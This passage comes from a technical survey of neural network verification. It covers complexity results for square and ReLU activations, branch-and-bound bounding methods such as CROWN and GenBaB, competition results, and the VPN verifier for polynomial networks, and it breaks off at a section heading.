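Its solution above 1 is μ = 2, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The margin is smallest at x1 = −1.8/3 = −0.6 and x2 = −0.8/1 = −0.8, where it equals 1.4 + 1.44 − 2.56 = 0.28. Since this minimum is positive, the network is robust over the ball.

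The bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues study have the same quadratic form, so a classifier with one such layer falls into the easy case.

### The same margin over a box

The example is not robust over the box in which x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, because the margin at the corner (−1, −1) is 1.4 + 0.64 − 3.24 = −1.2. Finding the worst corner is easy with two inputs, but a box with n inputs has 2^n corners, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

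The proof is a reduction from maximum cut, which asks whether one can split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that at least k edges run between them. Give the network one input per node, between −1 and 1, and one square neuron per edge, and let it compute

S(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4,

where the sum runs over the edges. At a corner of the box, every input is −1 or 1 and the corner describes a split. An edge between the groups contributes 4/4 = 1 and an edge within a group contributes 0, so S counts the edges that the split cuts. S is convex, so it takes its largest value over the box at a corner. The margin k − ½ − S(x) is therefore positive over the whole box exactly when no split cuts k edges.

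For a triangle, the best split separates one node from the other two and cuts two edges, so the maximum of S over the box is 2. The ball of radius √3 contains this box, and the eigenvalue method gives a maximum of 2.25 over the ball. Since 2.25 is less than 3, this proves that no split cuts all three edges. In general, a ball of radius ε√n encloses a box of radius ε, so the method for balls gives sound but looser bounds for boxes. For an image with 784 pixels, the enclosing ball has radius 28ε.

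Even so, the box problem for one hidden layer does not reach the difficulty of ∃R, because a short certificate exists again. The certificate specifies whether each input is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between at the worst point. At that point, the derivative of the margin with respect to each in-between input is zero, and this derivative is linear because the margin is quadratic. These conditions form a linear program, and if the certificate is correct, every solution of the program gives the same margin. Robustness is therefore coNP-complete, as it is for ReLU.

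Square activations have an advantage in approximation. Goemans and Williamson's relaxation of maximum cut finds, in polynomial time, a split with at least 0.878 times the largest possible number of cut edges. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P equals NP. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues ruled out every fixed ratio.

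### One hidden layer of ReLU, and two of squares

Verifying ReLU networks is coNP-hard on a ball as well as on a box, even with one hidden layer. This follows from a network that Froese and colleagues built from the Positive Cut problem. If (xᵢ − xⱼ)² replaces |xᵢ − xⱼ| in that network, the output becomes a quadratic form. It is then positive somewhere near the centre exactly when the form's matrix has a positive eigenvalue, which is easy to check.

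Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, points out that the proof of membership in coNP fails for a ball. A small change repairs it for the robustness of a classifier. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the inputs with a margin of zero or less form a region with flat sides. The point of this region closest to the original image is the solution of a convex quadratic program, which takes polynomial time, and one only has to compare its distance with r. The results for a single margin and one hidden layer are therefore:

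| Activation | Ball | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| ReLU | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A second layer of squares removes the advantage on the ball. Majumdar (2026), in *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard*, considers a system of quadratic equations zᵀQᵢz = 0 and asks whether a vector of length 1 solves all of them. This problem is ∃R-hard. Majumdar combines the equations into

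p(z) = B‖z‖⁴ − Σ (zᵀQᵢz)²,

where B is a suitable positive constant. On the unit sphere, the first term equals B, so p reaches B exactly when all the equations hold. A network with two layers of squares can compute the margin B − p(z), which is positive over the whole unit ball if and only if the system has no solution.

For instance, with B = 1 and the single equation z1² − 2·z2² = 0, the margin is 1 − (z1² + z2²)² + (z1² − 2·z2²)². It is zero only where z1² = 2/3 and z2² = 1/3, so this degree-4 network has no rational counterexample. The polynomial-time method also requires a single margin. If the verifier has to satisfy all of Majumdar's quadratic equations at once, one layer of squares is enough to encode them.

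### Verification with a tolerance

Irrational counterexamples matter only if the verifier has to be exact. In practice, one might accept a verifier that can err when the margin is very close to zero. Bournez and colleagues define a version of the verification problem that allows such errors, with a tolerance δ. The answer must be yes if some permitted input has an output within δ of the target set, and no if every permitted input has an output more than 2δ away from it. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. For robustness, the target set consists of all margins of zero or less.

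Their NP-completeness theorem for networks with six neurons per layer concerns this problem and covers most common activations. It requires that the activation be continuous but not a polynomial, that it have a continuous non-zero derivative at some point, and that a computer be able to evaluate it and bound its slope in polynomial time.

The hardness proof starts from a ReLU network of width 4 and replaces each ReLU neuron with a small subnetwork that uses the new activation. Four neurons carry the current values forward, and two approximate the ReLU. The approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer, but the construction keeps the total below δ/4, which preserves the gap between yes and no instances. The number of layers in each subnetwork stays constant, however small the permitted error is.

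Polynomial activations fail on this last point. With an activation of degree d, a subnetwork of c layers computes a polynomial of degree at most d^c. Fixing c therefore bounds the degree, and a polynomial of bounded degree cannot come arbitrarily close to the bend in ReLU. The subnetwork would need more layers to become more accurate.

Polynomial networks are still NP-hard to verify with a tolerance, as the maximum cut network shows. The largest value of S over the box is a whole number, so it is either at least k or at most k − 1, and a verifier with a tolerance of ⅓ can still distinguish the two cases. The network has one neuron per edge, so the argument does not cover narrow networks.

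Whether the problem is also in NP depends on depth. Bournez and colleagues prove membership by guessing a rounded input and evaluating the network approximately. This works if rounding to polynomially many digits changes the output by less than the tolerance, which holds for polynomial networks with a fixed number of layers. Verifying these networks over a box with the tolerance is therefore NP-complete, without the additional difficulty of ∃R.

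A tolerance of 1 makes the problem no easier if the depth is unlimited and the values inside the network may grow freely. In the proof of the new upper bound, Meiburg combines the squares of a system's equations into a polynomial F that is zero at a solution. If there is no solution, F is at least 8/Δ everywhere, where Δ is a huge number that repeated squaring can produce in polynomially many steps. A deep network can compute Δ and multiply F by it. The output is then either 0 somewhere or at least 8 everywhere, so the two cases can still be distinguished with a tolerance of 1.

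Polynomial systems outside the context of neural networks are also hard to solve in general and easier in some special cases. *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2018) proves that satisfying the constraints approximately is as hard as satisfying them exactly if the variables can be any real numbers. For variables in a bounded convex set, it gives an approximation algorithm for some systems that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial. Dropping some of the constraints instead of loosening them does not make the problem easier. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) shows that it is ∃R-hard to distinguish systems that have a solution from systems in which at most a certain fixed share of the constraints can hold at once.

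## Splitting neurons: branch and bound for ReLU networks and its extension to products

Exact verification is intractable in the worst case for both kinds of network, but a verifier rarely has to examine every case. Branch and bound quickly computes a lower bound on the margin, stops if the bound is positive, and otherwise splits the problem into parts that are easier to bound. In a ReLU network, the verifier can split on a neuron, because the neuron becomes linear once it is fixed on or off. The same procedure works for squares and products, but splitting them reduces the relaxation error without eliminating it.

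### The triangle relaxation

The verifier first computes limits l and u for the value s that enters each ReLU neuron. For an undecided neuron, where l is negative and u is positive, it replaces the equation y = max(0, s) with three inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

In a graph of y against s, these enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The two lower sides are the ReLU curve itself, and the upper side is the straight line between its endpoints. Every condition is now linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin that the relaxation allows. The search then proceeds as follows:

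1. Bound the margin from below. If the bound is positive, this part is finished.
2. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron and create two parts, one with s ≥ 0 and y = s, the other with s ≤ 0 and y = 0.
3. Repeat for each part until all of them have positive bounds or a counterexample turns up.

In the ReLU network of the two-input example, the margin is 3 − max(0, h1) − max(0, h2), with h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 both between −2 and 2. The upper side of each triangle is h/2 + 1, so the margin is at least

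3 − (h1/2 + 1) − (h2/2 + 1) = 1 − x1,

which can be as low as 0. This improves on the interval bound of −1 but does not prove that the margin is positive. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for instance, both neurons really output 1, while the relaxation allows 1.5 for each. The verifier therefore splits h1, and then h2 where necessary.

| Part | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
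| No split | 1 − x1 | 0 | split h1 |
| h1 off | 2 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 1 | proved |
| h1 on | 2 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | 0 | split h2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 3 − 2x1 | 1 | proved |
| h1 on, h2 off | 3 − x1 − x2 | 1 | proved |

The search ends with three parts, each with a bound of 1, which is the true minimum. Checking every on-off pattern took four linear programs, but with branch and bound the verifier doesn't need to split h2 in the part where h1 is off. In a larger network, if a part still has 20 undecided neurons when its bound becomes positive, the verifier has checked about a million patterns at once.

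### Backward linear bounds

Solving a linear program for every part is slow. CROWN, a method from 2018, replaces these linear programs with mostly matrix multiplications, which run well on graphics processors (GPUs). It starts with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer and works backwards to the input.

At each ReLU layer, CROWN replaces every output y with a straight line in s. If y has a negative coefficient in the current expression, a lower bound requires the upper side of the triangle. If the coefficient is positive, any line αs with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU curve and will do. CROWN then writes each s as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and repeats the step. At the input, the bound has the form A·x + c, and its minimum over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε is

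A·x₀ − ε(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|) + c.

This calculation gives the bound 1 − x1 in the example. The x2 terms of h1 and h2 cancel before the method takes a minimum, and interval arithmetic does not allow this cancellation. CROWN finds the limits l and u in the same way, treating each neuron as the output.

The choice of α affects how tight the lower bound is. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons that each receive x. Its output is max(0, x) − max(0, x), which is always 0. Replacing the first neuron with αx and the second with (x + 1)/2 gives the lower bound (α − ½)x − ½. The minimum of this bound is −1 when α is 0 or 1, and −½ when α is ½.

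Xu and colleagues optimise all the slopes by gradient steps, an approach now known as α-CROWN. With fixed limits l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But better slopes also tighten the limits, which are constants in the linear program, so the optimised bounds can be tighter than those of the linear program.

### Completeness and contradictory splits

Since fixing all the undecided neurons leaves only finitely many linear cases, one might conclude that branch and bound always reaches an answer. Xu and colleagues show that this is wrong for backward bounds, and their two-neuron network is the counterexample. Suppose the property to prove is that the output is never negative. Splitting both neurons gives four parts:

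| First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Backward bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x − x = 0 | 0 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | −x | −1 |
| on | off | x | −1 |

Both neurons receive the same x, so the last two parts are contradictory except at x = 0, where on and off coincide and the output is 0. CROWN cannot detect this, because it uses the splits only to replace the neurons with linear functions and then minimises over all x between −1 and 1. The resulting bound is −1, and there are no neurons left to split.

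Xu and colleagues prove that the search is incomplete without a feasibility check, and state that it becomes complete if a linear program detects every contradictory part in which no neuron is left to split. But the linear program must also bound the parts that are not contradictory. For example, if the output is max(0, x) − ½·max(0, x), both neurons can be on together. The output is then ½x with x ≥ 0, so its minimum is 0, but CROWN still minimises over the whole interval and reports −½. The published algorithm avoids this problem because its linear programs compute bounds as well as check feasibility. The algorithm runs these programs only when the number of unsettled parts reaches a threshold, 12,000 in the experiments.

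β-CROWN, published in 2021, builds the split conditions into the backward bound itself. It uses the same device as the multiplier μ in the calculation for a ball. If a part requires s ≤ 0, the method adds βs to the margin for some β ≥ 0, which can only lower it within that part. If the part requires s ≥ 0, the method subtracts βs instead. In the backward pass, this merely changes the coefficient of s.

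In the third row of the table, the first neuron is off, so x ≤ 0 and the expression becomes −x + βx. With β = 1 it is 0 everywhere, and the bound rises from −1 to 0. The fourth row works the same way, which proves the property without a linear program. Once all neurons are fixed, the best multipliers give the exact minimum for each part, by linear programming duality. If a part contains no inputs, the multipliers can raise its bound without limit. A verifier can optimise the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps.

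### Many cheap bounds instead of a few expensive ones

Xu and colleagues measured how much backward bounds help on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with a limit of one hour per property. For a network with 3,756 ReLU neurons, a verifier that solved linear programs took 2,855 seconds on average and timed out on 54% of the properties. Their verifier, which used backward bounds and the same rule for choosing which neurons to split, took 82 seconds on average and timed out on 1.6%. It examined about four times as many parts (1,439 instead of 365), but processed up to 200 of them at once on a GPU.

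Processing parts in batches did not help by itself. With unoptimised slopes, the batched verifier was slightly slower than the one based on linear programming. Optimising the slopes without batching made it about 10 times faster, and doing both made it 35 times faster. Computing many poor bounds at once does not help, because a part that never gets a positive bound just keeps being split into more parts.

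The number of parts also depends on which neuron the verifier splits. The usual rules score each undecided neuron by estimating how much splitting it would raise the bound. Some verifiers shortlist neurons by these scores and compute the actual bounds for those. Davis (2026) treats this as a special case of lookahead, in which the verifier tries out splits before committing to one. Lookahead can also yield facts about the network that help later in the search. It consistently saved time in two differently designed verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

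### Linear bounds for squares and products

The backward pass needs only a linear lower and upper bound on each operation, so it isn't limited to ReLU. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses this in GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to smooth activations, products and quotients. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

Take a product pq with p between a and b and q between c and d. Since p − a and q − c are both nonnegative, so is their product, and expanding it gives a linear lower bound. The other combinations of limits give three more bounds:

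- pq ≥ cp + aq − ac
- pq ≥ dp + bq − bd
- pq ≤ dp + aq − ad
- pq ≤ cp + bq − bc

GenBaB takes a weighted average of the two lower bounds and another of the two upper bounds, and optimises the weights in the same way as the slopes for ReLU.

For a square s² with s between l and u, the line through the endpoints of the parabola gives the upper bound s² ≤ (l + u)s − lu, and the tangent at any point t gives the lower bound s² ≥ 2ts − t². The largest gap between the parabola and the upper line is (u − l)²/4, so splitting the interval in the middle divides this gap by four. Splitting a ReLU at 0, in comparison, removes its error completely.

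In the square network of the example, the margin is 5 − h1² − h2². Before any split, the upper line for each square is the constant 4, so the bound is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, no better than with intervals. Splitting h1 at 0 leaves it at −3 in both halves. Splitting h2 as well gives h² ≤ 2h for a positive neuron and h² ≤ −2h for a negative one:

| h1 | h2 | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|
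| positive | positive | 5 − 4x1 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 5 − 4x2 | 1 |
| negative | positive | 5 + 4x2 | 1 |
| negative | negative | 5 + 4x1 | 1 |

So the square network takes three splits and the ReLU network two. The bounds are exact only because the margin is smallest at the corners of the box, where h1 and h2 are −2, 0 or 2. These values are endpoints of the intervals, so the straight lines touch the parabolas there. If the minimum were elsewhere, the bounds would have some error unless the verifier split further.

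### Where GenBaB splits

ReLU has one sensible split point, but a smooth function can be split anywhere. For each pair of limits, GenBaB looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the split. It does this once for each network before verification starts and stores the results in a table. This took 49 to 112 seconds for networks with a single type of smooth activation and about 12 minutes for those with products.

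Polynomial networks built from squares or products don't need the table. For the square function, the area between the bounding lines is proportional to the cube of the interval's width, so splitting the interval in half gives the smallest total area. For a product, the corresponding volume grows with the square of the width of the interval being split, so the midpoint is again the best place to split.

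To choose a neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the bound that would result from splitting each candidate. It updates only the operations that directly use the neuron's value, which gives a lower bound on the margin in terms of that neuron. It then uses linear bounds on the neuron in terms of the network's input, saved during the first pass, so it doesn't have to continue backwards through all the earlier layers as a full calculation would. An older rule for ReLU networks stops one layer further back and ignores the remaining linear terms.

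This shortcut made a large difference for some activations. On a network with sine activations, Shi and colleagues proved 9 of 100 properties with a generalised form of the older rule and 56 with the new one. Optimising the split points raised the total to 60.

### Results on networks that contain products

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on several kinds of network that multiply computed values together. A vision transformer, which classifies images using attention, uses products to determine how strongly different parts of the image influence each other. An LSTM, which processes sequences, uses products to control what it keeps in memory. The power-flow benchmark checks whether a network's plan for an electricity grid violates physical constraints, which include products, squares and sines.

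For the colour-image classifiers, they set ε to 1/255 and left out images that plain CROWN could verify or for which an attack found a counterexample. The last column of the table gives the number of cases where the attack failed, which is an upper limit on the number any sound verifier could verify.

| Network | No splits | ReLU splits only | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, handwritten digits | 82 | no ReLU | 84 | 98 |
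| LSTM, colour images, 32 neurons | 16 | no ReLU | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, colour images, 64 neurons | 9 | no ReLU | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| AC power flow | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

The large gains on transformers come almost entirely from splitting the networks' ReLU neurons. Splitting the other operations adds only one or two verified images per network. On the LSTMs, which have no ReLU neurons, splitting adds between two and five.

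Splitting helped far more with smooth activations of a single variable. On feedforward networks with four layers of 100 neurons, it raised the number of properties proved from 4 to 60 for sine and from 44 to 82 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. These results show that splitting smooth functions can work well, but they provide little evidence about squares and products. No network in the study is purely polynomial, and those that contain squares or products also contain other nonlinear operations.

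### Completeness when no split makes the operation linear

The GenBaB paper contains no completeness theorem, and the argument from finitely many linear cases fails for squares. If squares replace ReLU in the network of Xu and colleagues, the output is x² − x². The true value is again 0, and the property is again that the output is never negative. On an interval of width w, the best lower bound from a tangent and the upper line is −w²/4. This is −1 between −1 and 1, −1/4 on each half after one split in the middle, and −1/16 after splitting both halves. The bound approaches 0 but never reaches it, so the verifier never finishes, whereas with ReLU, fixing both neurons is enough to prove the property.

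The difficulty disappears if the true minimum is not exactly zero. If 0.01 is added to the output, 16 intervals are enough, because the error on each is then about 0.004. If the true margin is positive over the whole box, sufficiently small intervals bring the relaxation error below the smallest margin. If the margin is negative somewhere, it is also negative at all nearby inputs, and a sufficiently fine search finds one of them. The verifier must keep splitting every interval and take the split conditions into account, for example through multipliers. Completeness for a polynomial network therefore means that the search ends unless the smallest margin is exactly zero.

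How long splitting takes depends on the size of the margin. For a neuron with limits −2 and 2, keeping the error of the square within 0.01 takes 20 equal intervals, and reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many. A ReLU neuron never needs more than two intervals. With k neurons, the worst case is 20^k combinations instead of 2^k, although the verifier may be able to discard most of them early in both cases.

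### The present scale of ReLU verification

The annual verification competition best shows what these methods can do. α,β-CROWN, which combines the techniques described above, won every year from 2021 to 2025 (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, *Clip-and-Verify*) and again in 2026. The regular part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances on 467 networks. The table below combines the 2025 counts from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) with the 2026 rankings from Ladner and colleagues.

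| Tool | Properties proved, 2025 | Counterexamples found, 2025 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2 | 4 |
| CORA | 926 | 946 | 4 | 6 |

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on the same design, which combines linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. A deliberately simple entry that searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, but never splits, came ninth out of thirteen.

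The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its size is a poor measure of difficulty because some of its instances allow changes to only a single pixel, and such a small change leaves few neurons undecided. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, shows the effect of undecided neurons more directly by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more of them, which makes the same property harder to verify.

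Even the best tool can fail to decide some cases on much smaller networks. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on six convolutional image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 cases (5%) undecided. The worst result was for a wide seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The network classified 85.4% of the images correctly and had a verified accuracy of 60.3%, and the verifier timed out on 14.3% of the cases.

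Most networks with many products in the competition are smaller. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 with about 70,000 parameters each, and kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The power-flow networks, which now have up to 680,000 parameters, include quadratic functions alongside ReLU, sigmoids and sines. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace combines squares with a variant of ReLU. The competition's benchmark overview lists no purely polynomial network.

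## Splitting the input: the VPN verifier for polynomial networks

A verifier can also split the input region instead of splitting on neurons. Abad Rocamora and colleagues do this in VPN (Verification of Polynomial Networks), which they present as the first verifier for polynomial networks. The product form has no activations to fix on or off, but its margin has a second derivative everywhere. VPN bounds the margin's curvature over a box of inputs and uses that bound to derive a lower bound on the margin.

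### The search

For each rival class, VPN looks for the minimum of the margin g(z) over boxes in which input i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. It starts with the whole input region and repeats four steps:

1. Take the box with the smallest lower bound and cut its widest interval in half.
2. In each half, search for an input with a small margin by projected gradient descent.
3. In each half, minimise a convex function that lies below the margin. This gives a lower bound.
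4. Stop if step 2 found a margin of zero or less, which is a counterexample. Otherwise, discard every half with a positive lower bound.

If no boxes remain, the rival class cannot win anywhere in the region.

Projected gradient descent moves the input a small step in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its nearest limit, and repeats. Since the margin at any input is at least the minimum, the result is an upper bound on the minimum. The descent can get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one, so a positive result doesn't prove that the minimum is positive. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, which is why VPN can use the same procedure for the lower bound in step 3.

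VPN checks the rival classes in descending order of their scores on the original image. One counterexample is enough to decide the verification result for that image, and the runner-up class is a natural place to look for one.

### Making the margin convex

The convex function comes from α-convexification, a technique that Adjiman and Floudas introduced in 1996 for general optimisation problems. It adds a bowl-shaped term to the margin:

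g_α(z) = g(z) + α Σ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ), with α ≥ 0.

Inside the box, zᵢ − lᵢ is never negative and zᵢ − uᵢ is never positive. Every term of the sum is therefore zero or negative, so g_α is never greater than g.

To make g_α convex, α has to be large enough. Let H(z) be the Hessian of g, the matrix of its second derivatives. The second derivative of (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ) with respect to zᵢ is 2, and all the mixed derivatives are zero. The Hessian of g_α is therefore H(z) + 2αI, where I is the identity matrix, and each of its eigenvalues is 2α larger than the corresponding eigenvalue of H(z). A function is convex on a box if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue there, so it is enough that

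α ≥ max(0, −½ · λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue that H(z) has anywhere in the box.

In the square network of the two-input example, the margin is 5 − 2x1² − 2x2² and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The Hessian is −4 times the identity, so α = 2, and

g_α = 5 − 2x1² − 2x2² + 2(x1² − 1) + 2(x2² − 1) = 1.

The convexified margin is constant, and the first lower bound is 1, the true minimum. Interval bound propagation gave −3 for this network, and neuron splitting reached 1 only after three splits.

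The bound is exact here because the margin is smallest at the corners of the box, where the added term is zero. The exact method for a quadratic margin over a ball adds a similar term, μ(‖y‖² − r²). That term is zero on the whole surface of the ball, so the lower bound can always be made exact. On a box, the added term is zero only at the corners, so the bound is usually too low if the minimum lies elsewhere.

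### Bounding the curvature

At degree 2 the Hessian is the same at every input. At higher degrees it varies, and VPN needs a limit on its eigenvalues that holds over the entire box. For one entry of x(n) in the product form, with w as the weight vector of its newest factor, the Hessian follows from the previous layer:

∇²x(n) = ∇x(n−1)wᵀ + w∇x(n−1)ᵀ + (wᵀz + 1)∇²x(n−1).

The formula for the Hessian starts from a matrix of zeros because the first layer is linear. VPN evaluates this formula, and a similar one for the gradient, in interval arithmetic. This gives an interval Hessian, in which each entry is a range [Lᵢⱼ, Uᵢⱼ] that contains the true second derivative for every z in the box.

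An interval Hessian describes infinitely many matrices, so VPN replaces it with a single lower-bounding matrix, L_H. Its off-diagonal entries are the midpoints of their ranges. Its ith diagonal entry is the lower bound of that entry's range, Lᵢᵢ, minus half the total width of the other ranges in row i. The smallest eigenvalue of L_H is never greater than that of any Hessian in the box.

The proof uses the difference H − L_H, where H is any matrix within the ranges. Each off-diagonal entry of the difference has an absolute value of at most half the width of its range, and each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the half-widths in its row. Each diagonal entry is therefore at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least that of L_H.

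Suppose the only nonlinear term in the margin is x1²·x2 and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The Hessian's diagonal entries are 2x2 and 0, and both off-diagonal entries are 2x1. The three nonzero entries range from −2 to 2. L_H then has −2 − 2 = −4 and 0 − 2 = −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is −4. The Hessian's actual smallest eigenvalue over these inputs is −1 − √5, or about −3.24. VPN would use α = 2, although 1.62 would be enough.

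### A power method without the matrix

For images, L_H is too large to store. Each colour photograph in the STL-10 benchmark has 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 inputs, so the matrix would have about 764 million entries. VPN uses the power method to estimate the spectral radius ρ (the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue) without building the matrix.

The power method starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by the matrix, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The component along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue grows fastest and eventually dominates. VPN multiplies twice in each round so that a negative eigenvalue does not flip the sign of v each round. Since no eigenvalue lies below −ρ, α = ρ/2 is always large enough.

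The method only needs the product of L_H and a vector. The Hessian recursion consists of matrices of the form abᵀ, and (abᵀ)v is the vector a multiplied by the number bᵀv. Abad Rocamora and colleagues separate the positive weights from the negative ones so that they can also write the lower and upper limits of the interval Hessian as sums of such matrices. Each product then takes a number of operations proportional to N·d·k for a network of degree N with d inputs and k hidden units. With degree 4 and 25 hidden units on STL-10, N·d·k is about 2.8 million.

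Using ρ instead of the smallest eigenvalue makes α larger than necessary when the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value is positive. The margin 0.5 + x1² + x2² is already convex and would need no correction, but its Hessian has ρ = 2, so VPN sets α = 1. Over the box from −1 to 1, the first lower bound is then −1.5 instead of 0.5, and VPN has to cut the box into four before every part has a positive bound. VPN would avoid this by running the power method again on the matrix ρI − L_H, whose largest eigenvalue is ρ minus the smallest eigenvalue of L_H.

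The soundness guarantee assumes that both the estimate of ρ and the minimization of g_α have converged. For a symmetric matrix, the estimate of ρ approaches the true value from below, and the published pseudocode returns half this estimate as α without adding a safety margin. Stopping early therefore makes α slightly too small. Gradient descent that stops before it reaches the minimum of g_α returns a value that is slightly too high. Both errors make the lower bound too optimistic.

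### One α per input

A variant of the method gives each input its own coefficient αᵢ, so the added term becomes Σ αᵢ(zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ). If all the intervals have the same width, a valid choice is

αᵢ = max(0, −½(Lᵢᵢ − Σ Mᵢⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all other inputs j and Mᵢⱼ is the largest absolute value in the range for entry (i, j). This makes each diagonal entry of the new Hessian at least as large as the sum of the absolute values in the rest of its row. For intervals of different widths, one multiplies each Mᵢⱼ by the width of interval j divided by the width of interval i.

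Separate coefficients help when the margin curves downwards in only some directions. The margin

g = 1.4 + (x1 + 1.8)² − (x2 − 0.8)²,

which was robust over the unit ball, has a minimum of −1.2 over the box from −1 to 1. Its Hessian has 2 and −2 on the diagonal. A single α of 1 gives the lower bound −1.22. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the method leaves the convex direction alone and the lower bound is exactly −1.2.

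The disadvantage is that the row sums ignore signs. The largest row sum of absolute values in a symmetric matrix is never smaller than its spectral radius and can be up to √d times as large, or 28 times for a 784-pixel image. In tests on handwritten digits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtained tighter bounds from a single α for degrees below 5. A likely reason is that the ranges in the interval Hessian are still narrow at low degree, so L_H preserves most of the signs. As the ranges widen, row sums of their widths come to dominate the diagonal of L_H.

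### How fast splitting closes the gap

The difference between the margin and its convexified version is

g(z) − g_α(z) = α Σ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − zᵢ).

Each product is largest in the middle of its interval, where both factors equal (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2. The gap is therefore at most

α · Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ)²/4.

Repeatedly halving the widest interval makes every interval arbitrarily short, so the gap shrinks to zero and the lower and upper bounds converge to the true minimum. They converge even though VPN computes α only once, for the original box, and reuses it for all the smaller ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also prove convergence for interval bounds, but they verified none of their images using those bounds.

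Convergence slows as the number of inputs grows. If all d inputs may change by ε in both directions, the gap is at most α·d·ε², a sum of one term α·ε² per input. Halving one input's interval divides its term by four and leaves the others unchanged. For an image with 784 pixels, a single split therefore reduces the bound by about 0.1%. To halve the bound, VPN has to split 523 pixels, about two thirds of the total, which produces 2^523 boxes if it cannot discard any. Some exponential growth is unavoidable for an exact method unless P equals NP, because minimising even a degree-2 margin over a box is NP-hard.

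On images, VPN should therefore succeed mainly when the first lower bound is already positive or just below zero. The first gap is small when ε is small, because its limit is proportional to ε². The gap is at most 0.047α for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, 0.19α for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 0.43α for STL-10 at 1/255. Black or white pixels contribute only a quarter as much as others, because they can change in only one direction.

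Bounding the whole margin at once helps even without splitting. The network with output x² − x² + 0.01 needed up to 16 intervals when the verifier bounded each square separately. In the Hessian of the whole margin, the second derivatives, 2 and −2, cancel, so α is 0 and the first lower bound is exactly 0.01.

### When the smallest margin is zero

If the smallest margin is exactly zero, splitting never gives every box a positive lower bound. The published algorithm still stops once the global upper and lower bounds differ by at most 10⁻⁶. It then reports the property as true if the upper bound is positive.

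This rule can give a wrong answer. For example, the margin x² for an input between −1 and 1 is zero at x = 0. Robustness requires a positive margin, so the network is not robust. If gradient descent reaches exactly 0, VPN correctly reports a counterexample. If it stops at x = 0.00001, the upper bound is 10⁻¹⁰, which is positive. After ten halvings, the lower bound near zero is about −5·10⁻⁷. These bounds are close enough to end the search, so VPN reports the network as robust.

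The same can happen if the true minimum is slightly negative and gradient descent does not find a negative value. Such cases should be rare in trained networks, but they mean that the algorithm is sound only up to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. If it reported "true" only when the lower bound is positive, it would be sound but incomplete, because the remaining cases would end as "unknown".

### Degree-2 networks: VPN and Gurobi

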